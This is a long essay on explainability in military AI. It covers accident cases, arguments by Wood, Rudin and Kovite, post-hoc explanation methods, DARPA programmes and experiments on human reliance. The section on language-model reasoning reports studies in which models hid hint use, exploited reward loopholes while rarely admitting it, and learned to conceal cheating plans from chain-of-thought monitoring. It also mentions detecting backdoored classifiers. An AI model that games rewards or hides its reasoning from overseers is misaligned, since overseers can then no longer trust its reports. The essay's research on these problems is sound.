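The NTSB primarily faulted the crew, who had mismanaged the descent, accidentally switched off automatic speed control, failed to monitor the speed and waited too long to abandon the landing. It also faulted the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately. AirlineReporter's *Takeaways from the NTSB Asiana 214 Report* (2014) quotes the NTSB as saying that this increased the likelihood of "mode error", which means treating a machine as if it were in a different mode from the one it is in.

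Asiana accepted that the crew should have watched the speed, but argued that the autothrottle should have maintained it even after a pilot had switched to hold mode. According to KQED, American and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem. The disagreement is partly about whether a company should teach every pilot an awkward rule or engineers should change the rule to match what pilots already expect. Teaching costs less, but it has to work on every flight, including when the pilot is tired or busy.

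### Does an operator need reasons?

Wood argues that operators mainly need predictability and thorough training with their particular system. If a soldier knows when a weapon will work and when it won't, she can use it responsibly without knowing why. In his view, explanations of a system's decisions mostly serve the engineers who design and repair it.

If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody can read its explanations during the mission. Explanations given in advance are not much better, because angle, temperature and lighting may all affect what the software does. A full list of possible cases would be too long to use, and a shorter one would leave out some that matter.

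The operator of a supervised system can read its explanation, but may have only seconds to do so. A short explanation can omit the factor that misled the software, while a long one takes too long to read and may require a computer scientist's knowledge to understand.

Wood also fears that commanders will treat explainability as a "check box" and give an explainable system to people who hardly know it. In his comparison with animals, he describes his dog, Buddy, who has at least six ways of sniffing. When Buddy knows there is food nearby, he sniffs faster and more frantically. A stranger who learns this still does not know how fast Buddy normally sniffs, so the explanation helps her little.

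Other writers on military AI want more insight into how a system makes decisions. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a thesis by a US Navy commander, argues that trust requires both predictable behaviour and knowledge of how the machine makes decisions. A 2025 article by Lindelauf and Meerveld expresses the same priority in its title, *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*. Geopolitical Hub's *Black Box paradox* argues on legal grounds that a commander cannot exercise reasonable judgement about a target if nobody can reconstruct why a system selected it.

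The best practical argument on this side concerns failures that nobody has seen before. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives the example of a targeting model that was trained on forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. An operator who has used the model in forests for a year would know well how it behaves there, but not how it behaves in a desert. If the screen showed that the model had based the label "tank" on a shadow in the sand, she might realise that something was wrong. Without that explanation, she would see the same label and the same high confidence score as before.

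Wood could reply that good training would have taught her not to rely on the model in a desert. But trainers can only warn about problems that someone has anticipated or found, and a new paint scheme or an unusual kind of haze may be less obvious than a desert.

The accidents give each side some support. In the Tornado case, a short explanation on the screen might have read "descending towards you, no IFF reply". This was true, and a crew that expected an attack would probably have found it convincing. Practice with false alarms would have helped more, which favours Wood. But experience alone would not have been enough, because the crew was fully trained, and its training included trusting the system. The crew also needed to know that the criteria were broad enough to include a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

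Wood himself cites the *Vincennes* as an example of people working badly together and with their equipment. He is right that explaining Aegis's internal workings would have done little good, since it was the crew, not Aegis, that labelled the airliner an F-14. The captain lacked an explanation of the crew's judgement, which looked like a fact once it had entered the system. The reason for the label was weak, and if his screen had shown "one military reply, not repeated", he might have questioned it. Crowe would probably have disagreed, because he thought the captain would have had to treat an unidentified aircraft in much the same way.

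Asiana 214 is the most difficult of the three cases for a view that bases understanding on familiarity. A pilot may see an autothrottle hold the speed on many flights and reasonably conclude that it always will. To know when it won't, he has to learn how its modes work, and the NTSB criticised the written descriptions of them. A clear warning that speed control was off would also have helped, even without an explanation.

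Much of the dispute arises because "explanation" can mean either the reasons for a single output or a general account of the system. Wood's objections to the first kind are strong, at least when time is short, because the operator has to read the reasons while she is deciding. They are much weaker against a general account, which she can learn beforehand. His own standard, that she should know when the system will work, seems to require much of that account.

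An engineer could have written such an account for the Patriot or the autothrottle from the rules, but nobody can write one for a large image model just by reading its weights. Developers have to find the model's failures through testing, so the operator depends on how thoroughly they looked. An explanation of a single output is most useful for the failures they missed, provided it is accurate and the operator has time to use it.

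### Human decisions are also hard to explain

Kovite (2019) argues in *I, Black Box* that critics of opaque machines overestimate how well people can explain themselves. Kovite, a lawyer with the American Red Cross and the US Army Reserve, relies mainly on psychology experiments.

In one experiment, students who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as others to name Tide when asked for a laundry detergent. They said they thought of it because of the box or because their mothers used it, and none of them mentioned the words. In another experiment, people saw photographs of two women and chose the one they found more attractive. The experimenter sometimes secretly swapped the pictures before asking them to explain their choice. People noticed the swap only a quarter of the time, and otherwise they readily explained why they preferred a woman they had not chosen.

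Kovite gives an example from Afghanistan in 2011, when American soldiers called in an air attack on girls cutting grass with sickles, whom they had mistaken for armed men building a fighting position. The soldiers had been attacked every day of the previous week, which probably made them quicker to see danger. Kovite thinks a well-designed algorithm would be less prone to such biases. She argues that if researchers succeed in building machines that accurately explain their decisions, the machines' errors may be easier to correct than people's.

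The *Vincennes* inquiry partly supports her, because the machine's part in events was easier to reconstruct than the crew's. Investigators could reconstruct from the ship's recordings which buttons the operators pressed and what their consoles showed. But the crew's memories conflicted with the recordings so badly that Fogarty asked for a psychiatrist and a physiologist.

One reply is that a person's reasons can be useful even when they do not reveal what caused the decision. The air defence adviser on the *Vincennes* said of the colleagues who reported the descent, "I had no reason to doubt them". That may not be the whole truth about his state of mind, but his superiors could compare it with the display in front of him and conclude that an officer in his position should check such a report before passing it on. They could also question him further and hold him responsible. Nobody can hold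 a program responsible, but the people who built, approved or used it can be held responsible if the records are good enough.

Kovite also compares real people with machines that explain themselves accurately, which she admits were still a research goal. The Patriot shows that software, too, can be too quick to identify a threat. Its broad criteria had much the same effect as the soldiers' fear of attack, except that engineers had written them down in advance. Someone who reads such criteria can correct them more easily than a soldier's fear, but until someone does, every battery that uses them can make the same mistake.

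## Methods for explaining an opaque model

Nobody can tell from the weights of a large image model when it will mistake a crane lorry for a rocket launcher. But researchers can calculate something simpler, such as which parts of a picture most affected the model's output, and show that to the user as an explanation. Mohan (2022), in *Managing Expectations*, a brief for an Indian think tank, calls such methods "post-hoc", because they work on the output of a model that remains a black box. "Ante-hoc" methods start with a model that is simple enough to read.

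Suppose an operator's screen shows a photograph of a vehicle at a depot, with the label "rocket launcher" and a confidence score of 0.80. The vehicle is a crane lorry. Each post-hoc method would add different information to the screen, but none would directly show whether the label is right.

### Heatmaps

The simplest way to calculate a heatmap, or saliency map, is with gradients. The model gives each label a score, and the software calculates how much the score for, for example, "rocket launcher" would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. It does this for every pixel and colours the most influential ones red.

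Other methods are designed to produce a cleaner picture. Guided Backpropagation sets negative values to zero as it works back through the network's layers. GradCAM measures effects at a late layer, where the network has already combined pixels into larger features, so it produces a broad patch instead of scattered dots.

The operator might see a red patch on the crane's folded arm and conclude that the model identified it as a launch tube. She may be right, but the map shows only where the influential pixels are. The arm's shape, its colour or the shadow beneath it could each have produced the same patch.

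A red patch is more informative when it appears in the wrong place. Mohan mentions a classifier that recognised horses by the watermarks and copyright tags their photographs shared. A red patch on the corner of the picture would give a user good reason to distrust such a model.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, shows two heatmaps of the same photograph of a dog. One marks the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Rudin complains that researchers tend to show only the map for the correct label, which makes a method look better than it is. The operator at the depot should therefore also ask for the "crane lorry" map. If the two maps match, they do not explain why the model preferred one label to the other.

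Some heatmaps hardly depend on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) erased what a model had learned by replacing its weights with random numbers, one layer at a time starting from the output, and compared the heatmaps before and after. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomized.

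Two further methods gave a mixed result. After several rounds of scrambling, a viewer could still make out the photographed bird in the map. A user judging by eye would have missed that the underlying numbers no longer marked the same pixels as counting for or against the label.

In a second test, the researchers trained models on pictures with shuffled labels. These models memorised the training pictures but could only guess at new ones, yet some of their heatmaps still neatly highlighted a handwritten zero. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. A crisp red outline of a lorry may likewise come mostly from the photograph rather than the model.

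The two tests do not establish which methods are good. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the tested methods as fully passing. But in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), which ran the weight test on chest X-rays, Guided Backpropagation passed. By that study's own criterion, a method passed if, after all the model's weights were scrambled, its map resembled the original less than the maps of randomly paired X-rays resembled each other. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022), which applies heatmaps to data recorded over time, cites later work showing that results also depend on the data, so this test alone is not a sound basis for ranking methods.

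Developers can also design a model with its heatmaps in mind. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes an image classifier built so that users can see what each patch of the picture contributed. Its maps changed a lot when the researchers scrambled its weights. This test shows only that the maps depend on the weights, and a map that does so can still look the same for a husky and a flute.

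### Shapley values

The economist Lloyd Shapley published a formula in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort fairly among the people who took part. Researchers now use it to divide a model's output among the features of its input. The share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every group S that does not contain i, including the empty group. The size of S is |S|, and v(S) is the model's output when it has only the features in S. The second bracket is the amount that i adds to the output when it joins S. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the fraction of all orders of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i.

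Suppose the vehicle model uses only two features, a long tube-like shape (A) and eight wheels (B). Its output for "rocket launcher" is 0.1 with neither feature, 0.4 with A only, 0.3 with B only and 0.9 with both. The two features can be added in two orders, so each order has a weight of one half.

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 |
| B first, then A | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
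| Average | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The two shares add up to 0.8, the rise from 0.1 to 0.9. The operator would probably see a bar chart with 0.45 for the tube and 0.35 for the wheels.

She could easily misread the chart. If she assumed that removing the tube would lower the output by 0.45, she would expect an output of 0.45, but the model would give 0.3. The tube alone adds 0.3, the wheels alone add 0.2, and having both adds an extra 0.3. The formula splits that extra 0.3 equally between the tube and the wheels, and the chart does not show it separately.

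Twenty features can form more than a million groups, so software usually estimates the shares. It also has to simulate the absence of a feature, because there is no photograph of the same lorry without wheels. It may paint the wheels grey or fill in pixels from another picture, and this choice can change the shares.

All four outputs in the example come from the model, so the shares describe the model and not the vehicle. The tube would receive a share of 0.45 whether the vehicle was a launcher or a crane lorry. If the crew of a real launcher covered the tube with a tarpaulin, the output could drop to 0.3, but the launcher would be as dangerous as before. If most launchers in the training pictures had stood in snow, snow might correctly receive a large share, because the model would be relying on it.

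### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. Rudin's example is a bank telling a customer that she would have got the loan if she had owed $1,000 less. Software finds such an explanation by searching for the input closest to the original for which the model gives a different output.

For the vehicle at the depot, the screen might show that the label would have been "crane lorry" if the tube had been a metre shorter. If the operator measures the tube in another photograph and finds that the model has overestimated its length, she has a specific reason to reject the label.

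"Smallest" has no fixed meaning. A metre of tube and a pair of wheels are measured in different units, so whoever writes the software decides which change counts as smaller. Rudin notes that the minimal change may also differ from person to person. For example, one customer may find it easier to earn more than to pay off a debt.

The smallest change that flips a picture's label is often useless to a human as an explanation, because it can consist of changes to many pixels that are too small to see. Developers can restrict the search to realistic pictures, but they commonly use another trained model to decide what is realistic, and that model may be just as opaque.

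Rudin's main objection is that explaining an opaque model does not help an operator account for information the model never received. Suppose the operator knows from a prisoner that the unit at the depot lost all its launchers last month. The counterfactual about the tube does not help her work out how far this should lower the score of 0.80.

### Similar training examples

An image model converts each picture into a long list of numbers, and pictures that the model treats alike have similar lists. Software can compare these lists to find the training pictures closest to the new one. The operator might see five photographs, four labelled "rocket launcher" and one "crane lorry", and compare them with the vehicle at the depot.

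Most people find photographs easier to compare than bar charts, so example images can help explain a model's decision. Turek's DARPA slides, *1. Explainable AI (XAI) 2. Evaluating Difficult Decision-making*, describe a system by Rutgers University and GE Healthcare for detecting collapsed lungs, a common battlefield injury. The system selects the X-rays that should best teach a radiologist why the algorithm made its decision. In a trial, radiologists predicted the algorithm's answer better than they predicted the patient's condition, so they had learned something about the program that was separate from diagnosing the lung.

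The method can mislead when the training set has gaps. If the set contains no crane lorries, all five photographs will show something else, probably launchers, and their agreement will look like strong evidence. Two pictures may also be close for a reason the operator does not notice, such as the angle of the sun. The supplier may also keep its training pictures confidential and not let her see them.

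### The reasoning text of a language model

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Given a photo of a vehicle, a model that accepts pictures might write that the vehicle has eight wheels and a long tube on its back, and conclude that it is probably a rocket launcher. An analyst might give the same reason. But the model produces this text as it does any other, by predicting what comes next, and the text may leave out some of what affected the answer.

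In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models' accounts of their reasoning omit something that influenced the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so a faithful account would have mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in 39 per cent.

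The researchers also trained a model on tasks with a loophole that rewarded wrong answers. It learned to exploit the loophole more than 99 per cent of the time, but in most of the tasks it mentioned doing so in under 2 per cent of its reasoning texts.

In a military setting, the hint could be a file name. If someone had saved the photograph as "suspected launcher site", that name might determine the model's answer, while the explanation shown to the operator mentioned only wheels and tubes.

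A different test, also from 2025, gave more favourable results. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of questions without planted hints, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether river B is longer than river A. A model that answers yes to both contradicts itself, and its reasoning for at least one answer must be a rationalisation. GPT-4o mini showed a consistent pattern of this kind for about 13 per cent of the pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it reasoned at length, for 0.04 per cent. Claude did badly on one test and very well on the other, so a single rate of faithfulness makes little sense. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the figures are better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is now.

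Developers rely on reasoning text, but cautiously. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that they had caught a model cheating on programming tasks because it wrote openly about its plans. When they penalised it for writing such things, it learned to leave the plans out and often went on cheating. Later that year, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations recommended monitoring reasoning text, but warned that future training methods could make it less informative. On this view, reasoning text is much stronger evidence of a problem than of the absence of one.

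Müller distinguishes between the justification for a decision and its causes. Someone who asks "why?" often wants the justification. The operator can treat the model's text as an argument and check whether the vehicle has eight wheels, even if the text is a poor record of how the model reached its answer. However, this check will not show her whether the file name influenced the answer.

### Internal representations

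Some researchers try to find out directly what happens inside a language model. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published one of the most detailed attempts in 2025. They built a substitute for parts of the model Claude 3.5 Haiku from components that respond to recognisable concepts, and traced how those components affected one another.

When the model added 36 and 59, one group of components estimated the rough answer while another worked out the last digit. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. This is direct evidence that a model's description of its own method can be wrong.

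The researchers also tested their findings by intervening in the model. The model used components for Texas to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When the researchers replaced these with components for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. An experiment like this is better evidence than a heatmap because the researchers changed the suspected cause and observed the effect.

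The researchers said that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that analysing a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours. An engineer might use similar work to find out whether a vehicle model relies on snow, but it would take too long for an operator with forty seconds.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin thinks that developers should build models that people can read for high-stakes decisions, instead of explaining black boxes. Her first argument is that a post-hoc explanation "must be wrong" somewhere. If it matched the model completely, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the rest, and the user does not know which ones those are.

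"Wrong" is too strong a word for some explanations. A Shapley value, for example, can correctly summarize what it measures even though it leaves out other information about the model. But Rudin is right that users tend to mistake a summary for a complete explanation, and she would prefer to call many of these explanations "summaries of predictions".

A simple substitute model may use different features from the original even if the two agree almost every time. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that approximated COMPAS and included race, then said that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. Defendants might still object to the resulting differences between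 racial groups, but if Rudin is right, ProPublica's model could reproduce the scores without showing how COMPAS produced them.

Her second argument is that readable models are often just as accurate. A program called CORELS learned the following list from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
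3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but Rudin reports that the two have similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions on these data. The long form also leads to typing errors. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, and the errors are independent, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

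CORELS chooses its list by minimising

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. Suppose λ is 0.01. A list of three rules with 34 per cent errors scores 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37, and a list of five rules with 33 per cent errors scores 0.33 + 0.05 = 0.38, so the program prefers the shorter list. Searching through all possible lists would take far too long, but mathematical shortcuts let CORELS find the best one for the Florida data in under a minute.

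COMPAS and the short list are both wrong in roughly a third of cases, which may mean that nobody can predict arrests well from this kind of information. But a reader can at least see how crude the short list is.

The most persuasive example for Rudin's side dates from the 1990s, when researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a program that learned readable rules from the same data produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

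Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment was effective. A hospital that used the rule to send such patients home would have endangered their lives. The researchers decided not to use the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody could see.

In 2015, Rich Caruana, who had worked on the original project, returned to the problem with colleagues. They used a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each factor and for some pairs of factors. It was about as accurate as the opaque methods they compared it with, and doctors could find the asthma effect and remove it.

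A post-hoc explanation might have caught the asthma problem too. Rudin concedes that even a black box with an explanation would have revealed that another medical model relied on the word "portable" printed on X-rays. In both cases, someone also had to know enough to recognise the mistake. Any doctor knows that asthma is dangerous, but an analyst who reads that people who often change their phones are more likely to be militants may not know enough to reject the rule.

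Rudin proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) predicts that such a rule would make black boxes rare in these decisions. Rudin's weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

The weaker proposal would suit programs that score people from phone records and contacts, as Lavender reportedly does, because these data already come as named features. An army could test with little effort whether a short list of rules performs as well as a complex model. If it does, the need to keep secrets from the enemy doesn't justify keeping the complex model, because the army can show the rules to its own analysts without publishing them.

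### When the case for readable models fails

Rudin makes her claim about accuracy mainly for structured data with meaningful features, such as age or number of arrests. A photograph consists of millions of pixels, and the brightness of any one of them means nothing by itself. Nobody has found a short list of rules about pixels that recognises vehicles as well as a neural network does.

She argues that developers can still build some interpretability into image models. One design compares parts of a new picture with parts of stored training pictures and adds up the similarities. An operator could see that the model matched the crane's arm to a launch tube in a particular photograph. But a neural network still calculates the similarity, so the operator would not know why the two scored as similar.

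Free text is even harder. A program that summarises intelligence reports has to handle almost any sentence, and no one knows how to do that with a few readable rules. Staff could replace part of the program's work with a form that has fixed fields, but they would lose any information that did not fit the form.

Rudin admits that readable models also take skill and time to build. She thinks the effort is worthwhile when a mistake would have serious consequences, as it surely would in an air strike.

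Critics fear that people who know a model's rules will exploit them, and her answer to this works less well in war. She argues that in a well-designed system, gaming the model means improving, so a borrower who raises her credit score should really become a better risk. But a launcher crew that covers its tube with a tarpaulin only makes itself harder to find.

### DARPA's explainable AI programme

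DARPA ran the best-known research programme on these methods from 2017 to 2021. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha say it aimed to build AI that could explain its reasoning to users, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it would behave in future. The intended users included intelligence analysts deciding which of an AI system's recommendations to pursue and operators sending autonomous vehicles on missions.

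The agency followed three strategies. "Deep explanation" changed neural networks so that they learned more explainable features or generated explanations. "Interpretable models" covered the kind of readable methods Rudin favours. "Model induction" meant experimenting with a black box to build an approximate model of it.

Of the eleven teams that developed the technology, five worked only on data analysis, three only on autonomous systems, and three on both. The team at the University of California, Berkeley, planned to demonstrate its work on vehicle control and the strategy game StarCraft II. Charles River Analytics, a Massachusetts company, systematically added and removed concepts to see how they affected a model's output.

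A twelfth team, at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. The team was supposed to turn existing theories into a computational model, but this proved too ambitious, so it produced descriptive models instead. The Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the results, partly through experiments on users.

The programme started from the assumption that the most accurate methods tend to be the least explainable. Its call for proposals illustrated this with a graph, which Rudin criticised because it was not based on data and its axes had no units. Gunning and Aha themselves call the graph "notional".

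Guided Zoom, developed by the programme's Berkeley team, is evidence against a strict trade-off between accuracy and explainability. It uses an explanation method to check whether the evidence for a label resembles the evidence from training, and corrects the label if necessary. According to Turek, it raised accuracy on a set of aircraft pictures from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent, which removes about a ninth of the errors. Another of the programme's products, from Carnegie Mellon University, helps people detect a "poisoned" classifier, which an attacker has trained to make a mistake whenever a hidden trigger appears in the picture.

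DARPA's programme page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, promised a toolkit as the final delivery. The toolkit's later history suggests that testers have benefited more directly than operators. *CDAO JATIC* (2024), a post by Kitware, a software company that maintains the toolkit, says it is now part of a set of Pentagon tools for testing AI models. Kitware had just received $2.2 million for another year's work on this toolkit and a related one, and wanted to use heatmaps to help explain why models fail under difficult conditions.

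This gives some support to Wood, who thinks that explanations mainly serve engineers. *Interpretable Machine Learning* cites a survey that similarly found that organisations often use explanations for internal troubleshooting and do not show them to users. DARPA, however, intended its programme to deliver explanations that users as well as developers could understand, according to *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), by one of the programme's teams.

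Other countries started smaller efforts. According to Mohan, Sweden's defence research agency began a project in 2020, the Indian Navy called for papers on maritime uses that year, and British policy in 2022 made understanding one of its principles for military AI. She found no published measures of progress for any of them.

### What followed

DARPA's later programmes put more weight on proof. *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* describes an attempt to establish mathematically what an AI system can do, when it will do it and why. The agency argues that ordinary tests are like quizzes, and that a model that passes one may fail if someone rewords the questions.

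DARPA launched CLARA in early 2026 to combine machine learning with automated logical reasoning. Daigle (2026) reports in *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* that the agency considers the usual approach of attaching reasoning software to a language model too weak to provide real safeguards. CLARA is meant to join learning and reasoning much more closely, so that logical proofs can verify the results.

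A logical proof can be valid but unreadable. DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) includes an applicant's question about whether logical proofs would be enough to establish "strong explainability to humans", or whether teams should also plan for the ethics approval required for tests on people. DARPA replied that it did not expect teams to need such approval unless they were the programme's independent testers. Most of the developers may therefore never test their explanations on users.

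Interpretability is also a priority of AI Forge, a newer programme. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had called for work on interpretability, control and resistance to attack. The programme's report on research challenges (DARPA, 2026) draws partly on a January workshop with eight leading AI companies. According to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the report sets out 15 challenges in three areas, one of which is interpretability, and university-led teams will propose research to address them.

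## What experiments show about explanations and human decisions

An explanation helps an operator if it leads her to accept more of a machine's right outputs or reject more of its wrong ones. In many civilian experiments, explanations made people accept more advice, whether it was good or bad. Trials with unmanned vehicles gave better results, probably because the operators could check the software's reasons against information that the software lacked.

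### How researchers measure reliance

Chen and colleagues call accepting a wrong output "misuse" and rejecting a right one "disuse". These errors are also known as overreliance and underreliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also uses "overreliance" for leaving a decision to an AI system when that is inappropriate.

In the hypothetical example below, an operator reviews 100 vehicle labels without explanations and then 100 similar labels with explanations. In each set, 80 labels are right and 20 are wrong.

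| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 64 | 72 |
| Right labels rejected (underreliance) | 16 | 8 |
| Wrong labels accepted (overreliance) | 8 | 14 |
| Wrong labels rejected | 12 | 6 |
| Correct decisions | 76 | 78 |

Her overall accuracy rises slightly, so the explanations would look helpful in a test that reported only that figure. But she now accepts 70 per cent of the wrong labels instead of 40 per cent. The explanations have made her more likely to accept a label, but no better at telling correct labels from wrong ones. If the enemy began to use decoys and half of the labels were wrong, the same acceptance rates would make her right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 60 per cent with them.

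Asking people how much they trust a system doesn't solve the problem, because more trust in a bad system is harmful. Many researchers therefore record a person's answer before and after she sees the machine's advice. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), which studies people who watch for cyber attacks on drones, uses two measures of this kind:

- **Relative positive AI reliance:** of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the machine was right, the share in which she switched to the right answer.
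- **Relative positive self-reliance:** of the cases where she was right at first and the machine was wrong, the share in which she kept her answer.

Both measures exclude cases where the person and the machine agreed from the start, because those cases do not show whether the person relied on the machine.

### Civilian experiments up to 2021

Two influential studies date from 2021, before language models came into wide use. In several experiments with 3,800 participants in total, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York flats with the help of a model. Some people could see the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions.

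People who saw a short formula were better at predicting the model's output. But they did not follow the model more closely when that would have helped. People who could see a formula were also worse at correcting the model's large mistakes, such as too high a price for a small flat with three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers on the screen had overloaded them.

This is a problem for Rudin's argument that developers should build readable models, because people can read a model easily and learn to predict it without getting better at noticing when it is wrong. Her argument may still hold for analysts who have weeks to examine a model before anyone uses it, as the doctors who found the asthma rule did.

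Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge whether reviews were positive and answer questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), more than 1,500 people took part, and those who saw an explanation with each recommendation were more likely to accept it, even when it was wrong. The AI's advice improved people's accuracy, but explanations had no clear benefit over showing just the AI's confidence.

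An explanation can also lead people to trust a faulty system by hiding its faults. Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani tested misleading explanations of a black box that made wrong decisions. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that their 41 participants were 9.8 times more likely to trust the black box with a misleading explanation than without one. The sample was small, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but an effect that large is hard to dismiss.

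DARPA's explainable AI programme produced more favourable results. A 2021 retrospective by its managers reports that about 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, most of them online and unsupervised. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for people to need them, and the effort of reading them could cancel the benefit. The managers also concluded that explanations were most helpful when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases.

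That last conclusion seems to contradict Bansal's, possibly because DARPA's teams tested many tasks and kinds of explanation, some of which may have exposed errors that Bansal's did not. The retrospective gives general lessons, not a pooled effect size, and the managers were assessing their own programme. It is therefore better evidence that explanations can expose errors than that they usually do.

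### Persuasive text and examples

More recent work suggests that written explanations are particularly persuasive. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 healthcare practitioners assessed chest X-rays with advice from an AI. Some saw a heatmap, some a written explanation and some both. Written explanations alone led practitioners to rely far too heavily on the AI, but they could be helpful alongside a heatmap.

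The study also found that explanations were most useful when their quality matched the quality of the advice. If bad advice comes with a bad reason, a doctor can use the reason as a warning. A language model can remove this warning by writing a plausible reason for a wrong answer. The participants' medical knowledge did not fully protect them.

Showing users similar training examples, such as the five launcher photographs described earlier, has a comparable weakness. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples increased reliance on wrong recommendations, even though they seemed to make the model's predictions easier to interpret. Designers who only asked users whether they understood the model would have favoured the more dangerous design.

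Developers can instead make users think before they accept an answer. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested such "cognitive forcing" on 199 people, for example by having them make their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion. This reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people liked the most effective designs least.

The wording of the prompt may matter too. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts on people who reviewed AI-generated plans for writing tasks. A "what if" prompt produced the highest adjusted accuracy. A prompt about the plan's assumptions produced the lowest, below the group that received no prompt. The researchers did not correct for the number of tests they ran, so the ranking may be partly chance, but the results still give reason not to assume that any prompt to think critically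 will help.

### Controlling unmanned vehicles

Much of the military research builds on the three-level model of transparency by Chen and colleagues. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a program recommended a best and a second-best plan. Each person completed eight missions with each of three screens, which showed the plan alone, the plan with reasons, or the plan with reasons and expected outcomes. The program was wrong in three of every eight missions because it lacked outside information, such as intelligence or the commander's intent.

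People performed best with the screen that showed the most information. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of this research, they were also best at accepting the program's right recommendations and rejecting its wrong ones. They took no longer to respond and reported no more workload. In a second trial, with a slightly different screen, people again performed best with the most information but took longer to respond. The participants in both trials were college students.

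Much of this success probably came from the fact that the program's errors involved overlooking information the operator had. If the screen shows that the program chose a boat because it was the fastest vehicle, an operator who knows from a message that the commander wants to avoid noise can see at once that the program did not account for it. An operator looking at a heatmap of a lorry usually has no such information, and can only judge whether the red patch looks reasonable.

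Later studies have mostly agreed, with modest effects. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, 73 undergraduates chose between two vehicles in 150 missions. The researchers planned the experiment around their earlier finding that greater transparency improved the accuracy of people's decisions to accept or reject advice by 0.43 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found a benefit from transparency but none from showing the automation's confidence, which can prompt an operator to be careful but doesn't show her what to check.

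The results vary, however. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* notes that some studies found no benefit, and that one kind of failure was a bias towards agreeing with the automation. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* reviewed 17 studies. In the nine that measured situation awareness, transparency either improved it or had no effect.

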